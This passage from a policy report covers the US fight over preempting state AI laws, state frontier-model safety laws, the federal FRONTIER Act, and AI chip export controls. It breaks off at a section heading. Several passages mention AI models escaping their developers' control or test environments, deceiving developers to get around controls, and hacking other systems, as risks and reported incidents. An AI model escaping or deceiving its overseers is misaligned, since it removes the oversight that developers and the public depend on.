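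Cruz, Sacks and Trump made the argument about China. Abiri quotes Cruz's promise to "outrace" China instead of imposing "European-style regulations" on American developers. This was fully a security coalition, but the industry was divided. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard.

The opponents had less in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Both groups wanted to protect residents and stood to lose power. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, worried about chatbots and deepfakes. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters wanted states to be able to regulate AI at work. Populist Republicans such as Greene, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser,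 distrusted large technology companies.

Hawley opposed the moratorium even though he had introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American AI development off from China, a much harsher measure than most of his colleagues wanted. Like Dingell with the self-driving car bill, he accepted that the threat was real but rejected the proposed response. His position suggests that concern about China does not by itself explain support for the moratorium.

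### Would state rules lose the race?

Abiri argues that the case for deregulation holds only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and the extra speed provides more security than oversight would.

There is good evidence on both sides of the first premise. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to Abiri, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. Companies that already use an American model may also find it expensive to switch. But individual advances spread quickly. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The American lead on a well-known mathematics test shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024.

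Test scores can exaggerate how far China has caught up, because the scores of two models that both get nearly full marks cannot differ by much. A time lag is more informative. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, which covers only cyber abilities but suggests that an American advantage lasts months rather than years. American companies have stayed ahead by continuing to release better models, so supporters of blocking state laws need to show that those laws would slow the companies down.

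That second premise has the weakest support. Most of the narrowing that Abiri describes happened before 2025, when hardly any state rules bound model developers, so state rules cannot have caused it. Chinese companies also caught up under binding rules of their own. China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, although Sacks suggested in January 2025 that China would obviously not restrain its companies.

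Supporters can point to the delays that those same Chinese rules cause. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, according to research that Abiri cites. A delay that long could use up the entire American lead. Beijing seems to have recognized the problem, since it removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules. Abiri also acknowledges that American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

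Abiri's evidence that rules can help innovation comes mostly from other industries. The median drug review in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the regulator charge companies fees. A British program that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut approval times by 40%. These examples show that a well-funded regulator can work quickly, but not that 50 state governments would.

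A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers are 26 weeks ahead. If a rule postpones each release by two weeks without slowing research, the lead falls once, to 24 weeks. If a rule slows research by 5%, developers lose about 2.6 weeks every year, and the lead is gone in ten years, assuming that China keeps its pace. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Duties like these look much more like a delay to releases than a slowdown in research, and American developers released several stronger models during the law's first year.

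The third premise is more plausible than Abiri allows. A government that can use a powerful hacking model months before its rivals has time to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. If AI also starts to speed up AI research substantially, even a short lead might grow. Abiri accepts that the trade could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

But the benefit of being first depends partly on oversight. A company has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous, and protect it from theft to keep the lead. The administration returned to government testing in 2026 because of AI hacking. It could reasonably argue that national security testing is a federal job, but Congress had not made federal testing mandatory when the House voted to suspend state rules.

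Much of what the states regulate has no connection to the AI race with China. Requiring a landlord to explain why software rejected a tenant, for example, does not slow the training of a frontier model. The China argument is therefore relevant only to a small group of laws on powerful models, but the moratorium covered nearly all state AI regulation.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption have a better argument, which does not depend on China. Even if every state law is sensible, a company has to find out which ones apply, compare their definitions and keep separate records. Google can spread that cost over billions of users, but a startup with ten employees cannot and may decide to stay out of some states.

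The figure of fifty overstates the problem. Many AI laws apply to political campaigns, employers or government agencies rather than developers, and only a few states have passed laws for the largest models. Companies can also follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which reduces paperwork but gives that state influence over the whole country. S&P Global describes a letter in which Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy complain that New York's law on powerful models makes the state a "de facto national regulator". Their complaint has some merit, because people in other states did not elect New York's legislature.

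A patchwork of state laws is a reason to adopt one good national rule, but the ten-year moratorium would have replaced the patchwork with no rule. A federal standard could solve the problem while keeping duties to test models and report accidents. Some opponents of the moratorium, including Anthropic, were willing to accept such a standard. The argument for having no standard has to rest on the claim that regulation itself is too slow, which relies again on the weakest premise of the race argument.

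AI developers, investors, China hawks and the White House supported blocking state AI laws, while governors, attorneys general, unions, child safety groups and populist Republicans opposed it. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would burden startups and cause the country to lose its lead over China. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, and the executive order had overturned no state AI law by December 2026. Most of the safety provisions at stake therefore survived, although Colorado weakened its law under pressure from several sources. The security argument helps explain why the White House kept trying. It does not explain the change in Colorado, where the federal government argued about discrimination, and it did not persuade some of the Republicans most worried about China.

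## Laws and bills on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

A few state laws apply directly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify these models by the computation used to train them, and most have copied the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 order. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. California's governor vetoed a strict bill of this kind in 2024. The laws that followed in California and New York were much weaker, but by November 2026 members of Congress were again proposing several of the duties those laws had left out.

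### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. It covered models that exceeded Biden's threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train, plus some expensively modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

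Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and harm on a similar scale from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Security officials already worried about the first two dangers, and AI safety researchers had raised the third.

Wiener weakened the bill before the final vote. He removed a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several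 California Democrats in Congress opposed it.

OpenAI also opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that AI's importance to national security and competitiveness called for federal rules, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Supporters of the bill also argued from security, citing weapons as a reason to test models.

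Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they don't explain why, exactly a year later, he signed a law that also covers only models above the computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new law dropped the duties that AI companies had fought hardest, those that could have stopped a release or led to a large fine.

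### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer must also publish a report before releasing a new model, covering the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

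SB 53 also contains some industrial policy. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give university researchers and startups access to expensive hardware. The group must report by January 1, 2027, and the cluster depends on the legislature funding it. SB 1047 had a similar plan. Including the unfunded plan in SB 53 let Wiener make a modest offer to people who feared that safety rules would leave AI to a few rich companies.

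New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. That version kept the most important rule in SB 1047, a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

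Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul said she wanted to match California and give companies a common standard in two leading technology states. The industry lobbied intensely, and the political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had helped launch made Bores's campaign for Congress its first target.

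The rewrite did keep or strengthen some safeguards. It lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, added a state office to oversee developers and kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Published by large developers | Published by large developers |
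| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
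| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The drop in maximum fines shows how much weaker SB 53 is than SB 1047. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

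The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. The bill requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats presented it together. Its safety duties mostly came from the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. They would pay up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would also protect whistleblowers.

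Its main new idea was the independent verification organization, a private auditor with a federal license. Every six months, a large developer would have to let a verifier examine its unredacted records. The verifier would check whether the company followed the law and whether its precautions were good enough. The second check is much harder to satisfy with paperwork, because a company can document that it followed its safety plan even when the plan is inadequate.

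The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* puts the center's funding at $300 million over three years, or about $100 million a year, ten times what Congress allowed for it in fiscal 2024. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that both of the draft's main sections on frontier developers would expire after three years.

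In return, for three years states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium of 2025, because states could still regulate how people use and sell AI. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office nevertheless listed two California laws that would lose force at least in part. One requires developers to summarize their training data, and the other deals with watermarks. The document also described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", which would mean that federal law preempted them.

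The boundary between development and use is also hard to draw. A state could still set rules for how a company offers a chatbot to teenagers. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that if the company had to retrain the model to comply, a court would have to decide whether the law regulated development.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They left out most of the June draft's sections on other subjects, such as jobs and research, and made several safety duties stricter.

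| Duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published by large developers | Published, and must meet federal minimum requirements | Required |
| Outside checks | A licensed verifier every six months for large developers | A yearly compliance audit for large developers, and ongoing review by a licensed verifier for very large ones | Required |
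| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Emergency stop | None | The Commerce Department can suspend development, release or internal use | Yes, for serious and immediate danger |
| Highest civil fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties |
| State law | No laws on model development for three years | No separate duties on catastrophic risk transparency, audits or incident reports | States may be stricter |
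| Status in December 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In committee | Sponsors still writing the text |

The bill sorts companies into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also have a safety plan and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also let a licensed verifier judge whether its safety measures are adequate. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favorable reading from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, explains that the auditor checks whether the developer follows its plan, while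 the verifier decides whether the plan works.

The audit requirement applies only to companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A startup could raise $10 billion from investors, train a very powerful model and avoid the audit because it had not yet sold anything. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford an auditor, but it has little to do with how dangerous the company's model is.

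The computing threshold has a similar weakness. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. This makes sense if today's frontier models will soon be ordinary. But training methods keep improving, so a future developer might produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and officials would need Congress to change the law to cover it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies here.

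Verifiers would judge whether a developer has taken enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected damage of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were one in 100, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. The test therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even though the people who benefit from it may not be the ones at risk.

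Khlaaf and Myers West, who want democratic institutions to set fixed limits on risk, would probably object to this test. But the bill does require someone outside the company to consider whether a risk is worth taking, which no state law in force does. Neither fixed limits nor the bill's test will have much practical effect until verifiers can estimate the chance of a disaster, and current methods are poor.

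**Emergency orders.** The Commerce Department could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Willful violations would be a crime.

These rules would restrict the government as well as developers. The bill makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials relied on such a risk to repeat their 2026 order against Anthropic, they would have to state their reasons, set an end date and report to Congress.

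However, the bill is vague about when officials may act, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for risk managers, criticizes the emergency proposals in general for this vagueness. Officials who must guess what evidence is enough may act too late, or may suspend a harmless model and lose in court.

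### What counts as a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
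- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The first two items are weapons and hacking, but the third has no link to a foreign enemy or a criminal. AI safety researchers have worried about it for years, and it would count even if the model did nothing covered by the first two, provided the damage could be large enough.

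The definition excludes many serious harms, including discrimination, fraud against individuals, fake nude images and lost jobs. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations, those deaths would probably not count as a single incident. The June draft might have covered them because it left out the words "single incident", but the July bill restored the phrase and narrowed the duty. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military use of AI. It does not count falling share prices as property damage, so a stock market crash caused by an AI system might not qualify as a catastrophe.

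Leaving these harms out does not make them legal, since the July bill preserves state laws protecting children, state laws that apply to everyone, and state rules on the use of AI. Its sponsors can argue that a narrow definition also keeps preemption narrow, because states lose power only over the subject the bill regulates. This is a good reply as long as states remain free to act on everything else.

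The federal FRONTIER Act would require reports on a broader range of incidents than California's law, which requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The bill would cover any loss of control, including a model breaking out of its test environment without hurting anyone, and any unauthorized access to a model's weights. It would also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a planned test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

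### How hacking changed the debate

Congress had considered strict rules on security grounds before. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that did not advance, would have made developers submit advanced models to a federal testing program before release. National security comes first in its list of the risks from AI.

Anthropic's Mythos model strengthened the argument in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after the model was announced, especially among Trump administration officials. When Trahan introduced the June draft, she said that AI's threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" were growing daily. She and Obernolte also made a competitiveness argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for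 Artificial Intelligence*, writing that other countries were shaping AI standards around their own interests and that the United States "shouldn't cede that ground".

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. Days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department would have to consult the director of national intelligence. SB 1047 included a similar shutdown requirement two years earlier, when critics treated the danger as speculative.

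The same incident probably did not lead to the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, even though they appeared the same week, because a procedure with two kinds of order, hearings and court review takes longer than a few days to write. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also attributes the revision, including the change from 15 days to 72 hours for incident reports, to seven weeks of work. The incident probably helped draw attention to a bill the sponsors had mostly finished. Mythos is a more likely cause because it came before both drafts, although the state laws had already supplied most of the text.

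### Objections to the federal bills

Safety groups liked the duties in the June draft but objected to its preemption of the states. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said preemption would be a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control but thought the bill gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. Bullock similarly called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written".

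Consumer advocates worried about different laws. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft gave away protections for children, civil rights and consumers "for nothing in return". She exaggerated, because the draft included audits that no state had put into force and left laws on the use of AI in place. But her fear about future laws was reasonable while the line between development and use was unclear.

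Labor unions also opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner reports the complaint that it was a "giveaway" to the AI industry at workers' expense. In June, the sponsors could respond that the draft would require employers to give 60 days' notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. In July, they dropped the workforce sections, including the notice requirement, but they could still say that the new bill left states free to regulate AI at work.

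The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defends a single national standard. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and take companies to court, so the public would not have to rely on one federal agency. The FAQ compares this arrangement with the Clean Air Act. The comparison also supports the critics' case, because that act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants.

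The July bill's narrower preemption satisfied some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, had been concerned about the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed parts of the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It still opposed preemption and complained that whistleblowers no longer had any way to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill dropped that provision while strengthening most of the others.

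There was also a dispute about who should do the checking. Trahan's office argued that private verifiers could adapt faster than a federal regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* replies that a market of independent private auditors does not exist yet, so the government should do the work first and hand it over gradually. To reduce the risk of friendly auditors, the bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence, and they can lose their licenses if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Even with disclosure, verifiers would have a reason to be lenient, because only a handful of companies would be "very large" developers and losing one as a client may mean losing a large share of income.

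In a September 16 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organizations demanded binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They too were a security coalition, and they cited national security, public safety and the summer's incidents to argue for stricter regulation instead of letting companies write their own rules.

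### The proposals of November 2026

On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that met several of the objections. The preemption clause would become a federal floor that states could exceed. The government could order a company to correct a problem, whereas the July bill had no step between fining a company and suspending its model. The revisions would also create an Office of AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticized the July text for creating the official who would write the rules and license the verifiers in a single line among the definitions.

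The change to a federal floor is a test of why people supported the bill. The bill still includes the federal testing that some companies wanted, but it no longer offers the single set of rules that others were promised. Yandle's theory predicts that companies that mainly wanted a single set of rules will now lose interest.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It also contains a floor, outside checks and emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". Maloy put more emphasis on clear rules and on letting Utah set its own safeguards. Neither mentioned China.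 A day earlier, California had released recommendations for state-set safety standards, which the Bureau of AI counts among the new proposals for emergency shutdowns. Newsom's office promoted the recommendations two years after he vetoed a bill that would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the House bills in some respects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported his September call for a slowdown.

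Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. The charge is plausible. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so new testing rules might burden it less than its competitors. A government that can block training could also use that power against a competitor. And Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which puts it at less of a disadvantage if the law slows everyone.

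Other details don't fit the charge well. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on companies the size of Anthropic and spare most startups. Anthropic also opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have freed it from state rules. But it asked California to weaken SB 1047 before giving the bill lukewarm support, so it has not always wanted the strictest option.

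Anthropic may be sincere and still profit from such rules, so who writes the standard matters more than Anthropic's motives. If companies write their own safety plans and choose their own auditors, a large company has many chances to shape the result. The government standards that safety groups demand would reduce that influence, though agencies can also become too close to the industry they regulate.

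### After the midterms

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law on catastrophic risk from AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, and it lists no vote after that. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The bill's prospects in the House should improve. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight of AI companies and advises them to be careful about voluntary promises, because investigators may compare those promises with what the companies did. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 1047, is now asking the new Congress for safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But the bill also needs the support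 of the Senate and the president. It would make testing mandatory and let states go further, and Trump would have to change his position on both to support it. His own testing program is voluntary, and his administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

AI safety groups, consumer advocates, some unions and members of both parties supported duties on frontier developers, and Anthropic joined them on several bills. They argued that powerful models could help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. California and New York dropped the proposed bans on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines, but kept the requirements for safety plans and incident reports. The federal proposals restored audits and added emergency stops, though none has become law. Fear of hacking helps explain why members of both parties and the White House took up testing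 in 2026. It explains less about the text of the proposals, most of which came from earlier state laws. It does not explain why the states weakened their bills in 2024 and 2025. The weapons argument was already available then, but company opposition and the wish for matching state rules mattered more.

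## AI chip export controls in the annual defense bill

The FRONTIER Act would regulate AI developers partly according to how much computation they use, while export controls apply to the chips that do the computing. Export controls forbid sales of goods, software or computing access to foreign buyers, or require a license for them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters and opponents of tighter controls both say they want to keep the United States ahead of China, so both could argue from national security.

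### How the controls work

The Commerce Department sets performance thresholds for chips, and a company needs a license to sell a chip above a threshold to a Chinese buyer. The department either judges each application on its merits or starts from a presumption of denial.

The main measure is "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion and scores about 36,000.

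*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) summarizes the rules as of September. The government banned direct sales of Blackwell chips to China. On January 15, 2026, it had begun reviewing sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

### Two security arguments

China hawks want to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military and intelligence services. Some AI safety advocates support the same controls because slower progress in China would give American developers less reason to rush and governments more time to work out how to control powerful models. Chips also make large training runs easier to detect. A cluster fast enough to fall under the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a building with that many chips and its own power supply is much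 harder to hide than copied software.

Anthropic asked the White House for tighter controls in 2025, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, has also supported them. China hawks and safety advocates agree on the measure but may disagree about how to use the time it gains. Hawks may want American companies to go as fast as possible while China is held back, whereas safety advocates may want those companies to slow down.

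Chipmakers reply that refusing to sell to China is more dangerous than selling. They argue that Chinese companies depend on American technology as long as they build on American chips, and that cutting them off would give Beijing a reason to develop its own chips and create a stronger rival. Mills calls this position plausible but points out that it also helps Nvidia's and AMD's revenue.

The disagreement depends largely on whether China would give up making its own chips if it could buy American ones. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. The forecast supports the chipmakers' prediction that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. But Beijing was also steering its companies toward domestic chips, and its campaign for self-sufficiency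 began years before the controls. If China wants its own industry anyway, selling it American chips in the meantime mostly gives its AI developers more computing power.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would require the Commerce Department to determine whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make advanced chips if it had access to American ones. The bill would ban sales of the best chips regardless of what the department finds.

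### GAIN AI and the fiscal 2026 bill

Banks had tried a different approach in 2025 with his GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other adversaries. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2026, but the House did not. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft among the bill's supporters and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents.

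Microsoft buys enormous numbers of AI chips, so a law that put American buyers first would have helped it directly. In Yandle's terms, Microsoft was a bootlegger, although it could have shared the security concern. Giving American buyers priority was also industrial policy, and it would have done little to keep chips from China when supply was plentiful.

Nvidia lobbied against GAIN AI with the White House's support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the final defense bill left out both GAIN AI and the preemption of state AI laws. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported chips, was introduced in May 2025 and also did not become law that year.

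The January 2026 rule then gave each side something. It opened the way for H200 sales to China, which Nvidia wanted, but imposed a 25% tariff, capped the volume at 50%, and required customer checks and independent testing of the chips. Banks's office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule adopted GAIN AI's "core principles". This overstates the similarity, because the rule made it easier to sell a powerful chip to China.

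### Three chip bills in the fiscal 2027 bill

Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on April 30, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. The bill would require a license to sell China any data center chip scoring at least 4,800, and Congress would see each proposed license 30 days before it took effect. The department would have to refuse every license for chips scoring at least 21,000, a threshold between the scores of the H200 and the B200.

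The bill would also have banned chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, if they scored 4,800 or more. A company could therefore have sold the H200 with a license but not a slower new chip that met this threshold. Nvidia had responded to earlier controls by designing chips for China that fell just below the thresholds, which may explain the stricter rule for new chips.

In July, Senate leaders packaged the bill with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, as amendments to the NDAA. The ban on the best chips, which had no end date in the April text, would now last 18 months. Banks presented the bill as support for President Trump's existing restrictions, although it would stop Trump from loosening them during those 18 months. Banks also made a securitizing move by saying that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority".

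| Bill | What it would do | Changes along the way |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China and let Congress review licenses for others | The ban gained an 18-month limit |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or inventories for exported AI chips | The deadline for the main requirement became longer |
| MATCH Act | Press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines | Servicing the machines in China would need permission instead of being banned |

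The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose how to verify a chip's location. One option is to time the chip's replies to a server in a known place. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting a chip, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometers and the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. That rules out Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometers away. The test cannot show what the chip is being used for.

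Another option is periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman also objects that the version a House committee approved in March gives the government a year to impose the main requirement, and assumes, while disclaiming legal expertise, that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The point about surprise inspections is sound, but the quoted text does not prevent the department from requiring them.

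The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three chip bills with bipartisan support, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks's office reposted. The full House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22 (MeriTalk), mostly along party lines. The House Rules Committee had proposed attaching an unrelated voter eligibility bill to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

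The Senate never debated its version of the bill. On July 14, a motion to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, because Democrats opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Leaders withdrew the motion on July 23 (BillTrack50, 2026). Negotiators therefore had to work from a House-passed bill and a Senate bill that had never passed. No senator voted separately on the chip package.

### Nvidia, AMD and the White House

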